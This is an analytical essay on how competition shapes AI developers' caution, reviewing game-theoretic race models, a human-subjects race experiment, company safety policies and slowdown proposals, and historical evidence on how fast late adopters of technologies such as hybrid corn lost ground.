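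Waymo responded to the ban by pausing freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. This harmed its business far less than Cruise's suspension harmed Cruise's. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and its cars kept running on city streets. It had begun to bring freeway rides back by late July, after the restriction in May.

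## When actors choose how cautious to be

Firms adjust their caution in response to regulators, customers and rivals, as Waymo did after California's order, but the calculations so far have mostly treated caution as fixed. A cautious developer that sees a rival pulling ahead can shorten its tests, and the rival can respond by shortening its own. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to work out where this ends. In many game-theoretic models of AI races, cautious actors keep their share by giving up their caution.

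### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

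Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es to it, so it gains εes/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. It keeps cutting until the gain and the loss are equal:

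s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, which means that the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
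| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. More surprisingly, so does more information. When the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3. If neither team knows who is ahead, a close contest gives them no special reason to be less cautious.

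In all three cases, the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety. The teams accept a large chance of disaster without gaining any advantage over their rivals.

Adding teams can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

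### Why a tiny lead can matter so much

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that copy whoever is doing best. Two teams race to complete W steps and win a prize. An unsafe team works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. The model averages each team's winnings over the time it takes, so finishing sooner raises a team's payoff.

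In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything the teams earn along the way. If we count the average payoff of a safe team that splits the prize with another safe team as 1, the payoffs are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Two unsafe teams also split the prize, but they finish s times as fast and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. An unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize, so its payoff doubles. The teams therefore do better if all of them are safe when 1 is more than s(1 − p), which means

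p > 1 − 1/s

Copying leads to a different threshold. Safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. We can compare the sums of the two rows. Safety wins if 1 + 0 is more than 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds for the setback probability are 0.33 and 0.78. At a probability of 0.5, for example, the teams would all be better off if they were all safe, but copying makes them all unsafe. Above 0.78, safety spreads without regulation. Below 0.33, the teams are better off unsafe, although this counts only their own payoffs, not any harm to others.

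If unsafe teams are only 1% faster, the collective threshold falls to 0.01, but the copying threshold is still 0.67 because the unsafe team gets the whole prize however small its lead. If the speeds were equal, the teams would split the prize and the copying threshold would drop to 0, so safety would spread at any risk above zero.

The market for AI models isn't winner-takes-all, since a developer with a slightly worse or more expensive product keeps most of its customers. If the faster team gets 60% of the prize and the slower one 40%, the copying threshold at s = 1.5 falls from 0.78 to 0.45. A race to automate AI research might be closer to winner-takes-all if the first developer to finish could extend its lead over the others.

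The payoffs also assume that the safe team gets nothing even if its unsafe rival has a setback. Waymo's growth after Cruise's suspension suggests that a safe team can gain in that case. If the safe team took the whole prize whenever its rival had a setback, the threshold would be 0.54.

With more teams, at least one is more likely to be unsafe and win. For five teams and the same speed advantage, Han and colleagues put the copying threshold at 0.94. The collective threshold stays at 0.33, so the teams fail to do what would be best for them as a group over a wider range of risks.

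These results assume that every team is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race on networks. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few, but hardly changed when all had the same number. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few developers.

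### Long races

In a long race, the final prize is so distant that teams care mostly about what they earn at each step. Suppose each step brings in 4 for two teams to share, and safety costs a team 1. Two safe teams earn 1 each per step, while two unsafe teams earn 2 each before accounting for p, their risk of a setback. If p is above 0.5, the teams do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe. Speed doesn't affect this threshold, because two equally fast teams split each step's revenue evenly however fast they are.

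A team can also start safe and then do whatever its rival did in the previous step. This doesn't help in a short race, because one slow step is enough to lose the prize. In a long race, one slow step makes almost no difference, and this conditional strategy beats unsafe behaviour if p is more than 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers therefore end up safer than is best for them as a group, and Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

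That conclusion depends on the payoff formulas giving the conditional team no chance of a setback, even though it is unsafe in every step but the first against an unsafe rival. If the team faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.5 and the conflict would disappear in this example. The conflict could still arise if inspectors often caught unsafe teams, because being safe would then be advantageous even at a low risk of setbacks.

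AI developers seem to be in both kinds of race. They earn billions of dollars a quarter from their current models, so they have a lot to lose during the race, but some also expect a much larger prize for automating AI research.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Their analysis covers 338 online participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100, or the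 two split it if they were tied.

A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The risk was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%.

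Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, but it did not.

They then looked for other patterns in the data and found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For someone who had played Safe and was level in the race, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

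The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step of lead slightly raised the estimated odds.

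The rules may also explain why players who were behind took more risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had nothing to fear from choosing Unsafe. By contrast, an AI developer in second place can still have a ruinous accident.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A comparison group playing alone for the same rewards would help isolate the effect of competition. The finding that people respond to an opponent's unsafe moves is more robust, and it suggests that one developer's decision to drop a precaution can spread.

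### The number of firms and the price of computing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

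In the model, a firm that builds AGI can expect to benefit if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of building AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda said in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

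A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it first, and a catastrophe costs every firm 20. Two firms are already racing, with a 40% risk of catastrophe. A third firm that stays out can expect to lose 8. If it joins, the risk rises to 45%, and it has a one-third chance of being first:

(55% × 10)/3 − 45% × 20 ≈ −7.2

The firm joins the race because losing 7.2 is better than losing 8. But even the winner can expect to lose 3.5, and all three firms would be better off if nobody raced.

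*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a bigger potential catastrophe would widen the range of conditions in which firms race at an expected loss. In the example, the effect depends on how much the third firm's choice changes the risk. If the risk were 40% whether or not the firm joined, the size of the catastrophe would not affect its decision. But because joining adds five percentage points, the firm would stay out if its loss from a catastrophe would exceed about 37.

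*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment. In the example, charging an extra 6 to whichever firm caused the catastrophe would be enough. This would work only if the firm survived the catastrophe and could pay, so compulsory insurance or a deposit in advance might work better.

In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it increases the risk when there are more firms than the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can all help in some circumstances. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too, since they have less to fear from it.

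Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more reckless. Polborn, one of the same researchers, found in an earlier model (*Competitively irresponsible*, 2025) that most of the danger comes from having a second competitor at all, and that further competitors reduce recklessness. In the model, all players choose the same level of activity, and whether that level can last depends only on the most reckless player. Merging two cautious firms would therefore do little good if a reckless third firm remained.

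These resources are largely computing power, so governments might try to influence safety through its price. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only if a uniform increase in spending improves safety more than performance. If powerful systems are disproportionately hard to make safe, cheaper computing makes developers less safe.

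In the same model, a very large lead is good for safety and a small one can be especially bad. A developer with an overwhelming advantage can be careful without being overtaken, but if its lead is small, the developers behind it may cut safety to try to catch up. Subsidizing a safety-conscious developer can therefore backfire, because its rival may take more risks to keep up. The subsidy is more likely to work if the rival already thinks there is almost no danger, presumably because such a rival spends little on safety anyway. The summary recommends discounts for developers that pass a safety audit over general price changes.

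A firm may also gain by letting its rival go first. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms can release their AI now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gets a larger market share, but its experience shows both firms whether the technology is safe. If the advantage of being first is large, both may release too early. If private testing is imprecise and the two systems are similar, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's accidents, a benefit of caution that the earlier growth calculations left out.

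### When firms can see each other slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world but thought it would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what two firms would need in order to stop.

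In their model, developing the technology further risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Stopping is also permanent, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they always stop at or before a particular level of risk. The first firm can stop safely because it knows the other will see this and prefer to stop too. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain.

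The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival would ever stop. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster. If it is moderate, they could either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can then make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's decision is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous seems to conflict with this, but the teams in their model know about each other's ability and choose their precautions only once, so they can't reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see what their rivals do and respond to it. Letting inspectors confirm that two developers have both stopped training could reduce the pressure to cut corners, even though publishing how close they are to each other could increase it.

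A second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. There is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on h, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the safe limit:

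- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep up a permanent joint slowdown.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is stable and permanent racing isn't.
- In between, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

In one of their examples, safety advances at half of full speed, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With h at 0.9, two firms that keep pace with safety are each 16% better off than two that race. But neither firm can secure this gain alone. If one has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader does about 1.5% worse by waiting for the rival to catch up than by racing at once.

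More danger makes cooperation easier in this model, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A leader that slows down reduces the risk for a while, because its rival is still behind. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms also help.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to cooperate on a slowdown. If rivals learn about a new model only when it is released, its developer can build up a lead before anyone responds. A longer delay before rivals find out makes cheating more attractive, and when the danger is moderate, the slowdown lasts only if this delay is short enough. AI companies already use new models internally before releasing them, so an agreement that covered only released products would leave a large gap.

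*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that countries or companies have an interest in racing. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the gains from winning and underestimate the risks of haste, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, each side does better by holding back, at least as long as the other side does too. Advocates usually treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A government that wrongly believed this could start a race that neither side wanted.

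### Safety policies and calls to slow down

AI companies have written some of this conditional reasoning into their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to first confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and remaining more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision, under which Anthropic would also tell the US government that the danger was high and argue for regulation.

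In February 2026, Anthropic made larger changes to its policy. It dropped a commitment to unilaterally stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate, and distinguished what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It reasoned that stopping while less careful rivals continued might not make the world safer. Later that year, it still accepted the six-week postponement and the 14-day wait, which its rivals had not matched, so its caution has not simply declined under competition.

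These clauses resemble the conditional strategy in the long race, which starts safe and then copies its rival. They could discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards, since it would lose part of its advantage when others followed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat to race after any violation sustains a joint slowdown. But the threat works only on a rival that is already cooperating. If one developer never had comparable safeguards, the clause gives everyone else a reason to loosen theirs. Participants in the experiment often answered one unsafe move with another, which shows how the loosening might spread.

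A joint slowdown would avoid the problem, and support for one grew quickly in 2026. An open letter published in July asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him.

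In November, Amodei proposed that a law might include the 60- to 90-day wait between generations, compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

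The companies' support for regulation is consistent with more than one motive. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm that would prefer to go slower if its rivals did too would ask for such rules, but so would a firm that wanted to keep out new competitors. The two motives are especially hard to separate because some race models recommend having fewer competitors, which an established company would also want.

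The details of a law are better evidence of whom it favours than the motives of its supporters. A waiting period that applies only to the most powerful models mostly restrains the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. Compulsory assessments cost a small developer a larger fraction of its revenue, so requiring them of everyone would favour large companies. An exemption for developers well behind the frontier would address much of the criticism, though it would have to end before those developers became dangerous.

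### Changing what competition rewards

A law that binds every American developer would still leave countries competing with one another. Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that if unrestrained competition leads by default to a future without what we value, people can avoid this in the long run only by taking control of their own evolution. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that competition will lead there or that it won't.

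He proposes changing the fitness function, the relation between an actor's characteristics and how fast it grows or multiplies. Suppose developers that skip safety tests grow 10 percentage points a year faster than those that don't. A penalty that cut the growth of those skipping tests by more than 10 points would reverse the selection, and careful developers would gain share without sacrificing anything further or persuading their rivals to share their values.

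One country can impose such a penalty on its own companies, but if the penalty slows its economy, the country may lose ground to others without one. Selection then continues among countries instead of companies. Bostrom therefore thinks control would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Competition could continue below that level, under rules the authority sets.

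Bostrom also suggests in *What is a Singleton?* that without such an arrangement, a person or group that gained an enormous advantage from a new technology might take most of the world's resources and form its own singleton. A singleton that people set up beforehand could divide the benefits more fairly.

The main risk he sees is that the singleton turns out to be bad. People can sometimes flee a badly governed state, and other states can resist or outperform it. A singleton would have no outside rivals. It would also have to prevent anyone from becoming strong enough to escape its rules, which would make a mistake at the top very hard to correct.

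## How quickly late adopters lost ground in past technologies

Controls as strong as a singleton are worth their risks only if competition displaces restrained actors faster than milder measures can protect them. Past technologies give a rough idea of how fast displacement happens. Some producers were late to adopt better ways of making steel or growing corn, and researchers have measured how fast the old methods lost share. In a few cases we can also work out how far the late adopters fell behind, and they usually lost much less ground than the old methods did.

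### New products and old ones

In 1971, John Fisher and Robert Pry collected data on 17 cases in which a new product or process replaced an old one. When they plotted the ratio of the new product's share to the old one's on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line, as they do in the two-actor model when the growth gap is constant. They summarized each case by its takeover time, the number of years the new product takes to go from 10% to 90% of the two products' combined total. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) reproduces the whole list.

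When a share rises from 10% to 90%, its log-odds rise by 4.39, so dividing 4.39 by the takeover time in years gives the yearly change in log-odds. A yearly change of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points in annual growth rates.

| New product | Old product | Takeover time | Change in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | Natural rubber | 58 years | 0.08 |
| Margarine | Butter | 56 years | 0.08 |
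| Open-hearth steel | Bessemer steel | 42 years | 0.10 |
| Titanium dioxide paint pigment | Lead and zinc pigments | 26 years | 0.17 |
| Organic insecticides | Inorganic insecticides | 19 years | 0.23 |
| Basic oxygen steel | Open-hearth steel | 10.5 years | 0.42 |
| Detergent (United States) | Soap | 8.75 years | 0.50 |

These gaps are large, but they are between products rather than between the firms that made them. A steelmaker with open-hearth furnaces could build an oxygen furnace and keep its customers while the old process lost share. Cautious ways of developing AI could disappear in the same way, even if every firm that used them stayed in business.

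The method has had some success at prediction. Peterka and Fleck report that Cesare Marchetti applied it to data from before 1940 and predicted oil's share of American energy use up to 1970 with an error of less than one percent.

Fisher and Pry's own list is weaker evidence, because much of it was forecast. By the midpoints and takeover times they gave, ten of the 17 new products had not yet reached 90% when they published. They expected plastic to be halfway through replacing metal in cars by 1981, but cars are still mostly metal. They also expected margarine to reach 90% in about 1985, but Americans now eat more butter than margarine. Evidently, a takeover that follows a straight line through its first half won't necessarily complete the second.

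We also can't tell from the line why the new product is winning. Peterka derives it from reinvestment, since the more profitable technology earns more money to expand with. This derivation requires the difference in profit to stay roughly constant for decades. Fleck derives much the same curve from people learning about the technology from one another, but nobody can measure the speed of this learning until the takeover is under way. The line also seems to fit steelmaking in the Soviet Union, where planners, rather than profit-seeking firms, decided which furnaces to build.

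### Hybrid corn

The spread of hybrid corn shows more clearly what late adopters lost. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of the seed in different parts of the United States and summarized the differences among areas with three numbers: when the spread began, how fast it went, and the level at which it stopped.

Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributes most of the variation in adoption speed to profit. Hybrid seed yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary seed almost everywhere, which meant an extra 8–10 bushels an acre on land that produced 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that produced 20. Farmers with good land and many acres of corn switched fastest. In Iowa, hybrid seed went from about 12% to 88% of the acreage in four years, so its log-odds rose by about 1.0 a year, twice as fast as detergent's.

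An Iowa farmer who kept the old seed lost ground far more slowly. The harvest was 13–17% smaller than it would have been with hybrid seed, which meant a one-time drop of 0.14–0.18 in the log-odds of the farmer's share against an otherwise equal neighbour. The farmer could buy hybrid seed the next spring and match the neighbour's yield that autumn. The only lasting loss was the income missed in the meantime and whatever it would have paid for.

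Most farmers were cautious. They doubted that the new corn was any good, and almost none planted all their acreage with it the first time. A farmer who tried it on a tenth of the land for a year gave up at most 18% of one ordinary harvest to find out whether it worked. Such a trial is about as close as farming comes to a staged release of an AI system, and the farmer lost little by it because the seed was still on sale a year later.

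Other farmers were late for reasons they couldn't control. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. Hybrid seed covered 10% of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that level until after 1948. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the use of hybrid seed levelled off at 30–60%. It wasn't profitable on the poorer land there, so farmers who never adopted it lost nothing.

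### Countries

Technologies have been slow to cross borders. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on data for 15 technologies in 166 countries. In their model, differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

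*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separately measures two ways a country can be behind. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived, adjusted for the size of its economy. For 25 major technologies, the lag averaged 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to six for the internet. Lags have shrunk over time, fastest in poor countries, but the gap in intensity has widened. Non-Western countries use the average technology at 47% of the Western level.

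A government that tests AI systems for two years and then lets everyone use them freely adds two years to the adoption lag. If it instead requires human review of AI decisions indefinitely, it lowers the intensity of use. According to Comin and Mestieri, lags explain much of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and intensity explains it in the twentieth. If caution works in a similar way, permanent restrictions are more worrying than delays.

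Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of average income in Western countries to that in the rest rose from 1.9 to 7.2. This is a growth gap of only 0.74 points a year:

ln(7.2 / 1.9) / 180 ≈ 0.0074

In Comin and Mestieri's model, the differences in lags and intensity would have widened the ratio 2.9-fold by themselves, which is equivalent to a growth gap of about 0.6 percentage points a year. They don't try to explain why poor countries used technology less, but they mention taxes, interest groups that block a technology, scarce credit and missing roads as possible reasons. Some of these would also have held back growth in other ways.

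Countries do catch up on individual technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, put the average rate of convergence at 4% a year, which closes half of a gap in about 17 years. For AI developers, a catch-up rate of about 1 a year seems reasonable, which is 25 times as high. This convergence is compatible with the widening in Comin and Mestieri's data, because newer technologies open larger gaps before countries have closed the old ones. A cautious developer that delays every model faces the same problem on a shorter timescale.

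Recent technologies have reached countries much sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, adds mobile networks and clean energy to the data. Third-generation mobile networks reached countries an average of seven years after their invention, and fourth-generation networks took two. By the paper's measure, developing economies use fourth-generation networks 35% more intensively than advanced ones, but this measure counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. For personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, intensity of use in developing economies is still 43–50% of the level in advanced ones.

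Shorter lags don't help if growth speeds up by more than the lags shrink, because the same delay leaves a follower further behind when the leader is growing faster. A commenter on Davidson's Forethought essay objected to the idea that copying would keep other countries competitive, arguing that human engineers would need months to reverse-engineer a new product, however fast the leader's economy was growing. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI to help them, but conceded that if their AI was six months behind during a very rapid takeoff, copying could plausibly be too slow, at least until progress at the frontier levelled off.

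### Britain's share of world output

Davidson claims that a leader in AI could come to produce most of the world's output, and he supports this with the example of Britain. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and his footnote puts it at 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900. The log-odds of that share therefore rose from −4.60 to −2.44 in 400 years, which means Britain's output grew an average of 0.54 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's.

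He calculates that a similar rise would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%. At Britain's average pace, that would take roughly 400 years. To do it in ten years, the United States would have to grow 21 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. AI might make that possible, but Britain's history gives no evidence that it would.

The starting figure is also uncertain. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003) explains that the most comprehensive evidence for the centuries before 1820 is about population, not income. If Britain's true share in 1500 was 2%, the average gap falls to 0.36 points, and if it was 0.5%, the gap rises to 0.71. The industrial revolution began more than two centuries after 1500, so some of the eightfold rise was not due to factories.

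Income per person in Britain also grew slowly. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that it grew by 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48% from 1700 to 1870, which he doesn't consider particularly fast. He thinks Britain pulled ahead because its economy seldom shrank. As with accidents, avoiding bad years can matter as much to a country's growth as having very good ones.

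Britain industrialised first but did not stay ahead. Other countries were copying its industry by the late nineteenth century, and the United States had higher income per person by the early twentieth. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry already produced 50% more per worker than British industry in 1870 and twice as much on the eve of the First World War. Industrial output per worker therefore grew about 0.65 percentage points a year faster in the United States, which had industrialised later.

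### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is a clear case of competition ending a way of life. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how this probably happened. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming.

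Farming populations may have grown only very slightly faster than foraging ones. If farmers went from 1% to 99% of the people in a region in 2,000 years, their numbers grew 0.46 percentage points a year faster than the foragers'. If it took 5,000 years, the gap was 0.18 points, and over a 50-year lifetime the farmers would have gained less than 10% on their neighbours, a trend nobody would have noticed. The foragers' loss was absolute as well as relative, because the two groups were competing for a fixed amount of land.

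Farming spread even though early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than foragers. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen farming if they could, but Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world to stop it.

Assadi accepts that some competitive disadvantages can persist. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks makes them less competitive, and the restrictions have lasted. One reason he gives is that technology now changes too fast for selection to eliminate every disadvantage. If a country grew 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the others, its share of the total would take about 440 years to fall from half to a tenth, and what counts as an advantage would change many times before then. If technological progress eventually stopped, even small disadvantages would have time to add up.

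### Why late adopters were late

Few of these late adopters held back out of concern for safety, which is the kind of caution that matters for AI. Griliches found it very hard to tell whether hybrid corn spread slowly because the land was poor or because the people were poor, since the two went together in most of the country. Comin and colleagues find that countries rank in much the same order for one technology as for another. That pattern suggests poverty or bad government more than caution, since a country worried about safety would be late only with dangerous technologies. A poor country that adopts late would probably have grown slowly anyway, so the historical gaps may overstate what a rich and well-informed actor would lose by waiting.

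In some cases the new product was the safer one. Titanium dioxide replaced lead pigments, which are poisonous, so the painters who switched last were the less careful ones. Organic insecticides were the opposite case. They included DDT, which the United States banned for most uses in 1972, and every tonne of DDT used adds to the new technology's share in the takeover curve.

Researchers also tend to study technologies that succeeded. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, remarks that every economist knows the story of hybrid corn, which was a success. Comin and Mestieri likewise chose major technologies with good data from both rich and poor countries. Products that failed, or that governments withdrew after an accident, seldom leave a long enough record to plot. A dataset of successes therefore omits cases in which slow adopters came out ahead, as Waymo did after Cruise's robotaxis lost their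 permits.

### AI tools and the output of firms

Firms that use AI rather than develop it are probably most comparable to the corn farmers, since latecomers can also buy the tool. How much latecomers lose before they buy it depends on how much of the tool's advantage reaches the finished product.

MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If these figures applied to two otherwise identical software firms, the one that refused to use AI would fall behind much less in releases than in coding activity.

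| Measure | Firm with AI, relative to firm without | Share of the firm without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up to 2.8 times | As low as 26% |
| Software releases | 1.3 times | 43% |
| Downloads | Less than 1.3 times | Above 43% |

In natural logarithms, a 180% gain in code written is 1.03 and a 30% gain in software released is 0.26, so about three quarters of the advantage disappears before release. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what doesn't, and AI speeds up these steps less. Users also have limited time to try new programs. An outsider who judged the cautious firm by how much code it writes would overestimate how far it had fallen behind, since it may have lost only a few points of market share.

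None of these measures is revenue, so they can't show whether firms that use AI grow faster. The earlier results for manufacturers suggest a modest effect, since a 10% rise in productivity went with about 2 percentage points of extra growth in a single year. If a 30% rise in releases were worth as much as a 30% rise in productivity, the firm with AI would grow about 5 percentage points faster for one year. Software customers may respond more strongly than buyers of machinery, but extra releases that few people download are probably worth less than extra productivity.

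If growing, well-run firms are the first to buy AI, as the farmers with the best land were with hybrid seed, then comparing the growth rates of early and late adopters would exaggerate its benefit. A better comparison would use similar firms that got access to the same tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

The loss also depends on how fast the tools improve. If the gain in releases stays at 30%, a firm that refuses AI is 23% behind in releases, and a firm that tests the tools for a year catches up once it starts using them. If the gain grew by another 30% every year, a firm that never adopted would face a growth gap of 26 points, while one that always used last year's tools would stay 23% behind. But late adopters may need time to reorganise their work around a tool, as southern farmers needed seed bred for their soil, and firms that started earlier will already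 have reorganised.

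## How fast activity moves to places with weaker rules

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a place or type of firm where the rules are weaker. If a country's rules make a new tool expensive to build or sell, the companies that build it may go elsewhere. By contrast, a firm that tests the tool for a year can still buy it afterwards.

Activity comes under weaker rules in three main ways. A company can relocate, or move only one activity, such as a factory or a data centre. Business can shift to a kind of firm that the rules don't cover, without anyone moving. Or companies can stay where they are and press their government to relax the rules, often by threatening to leave.

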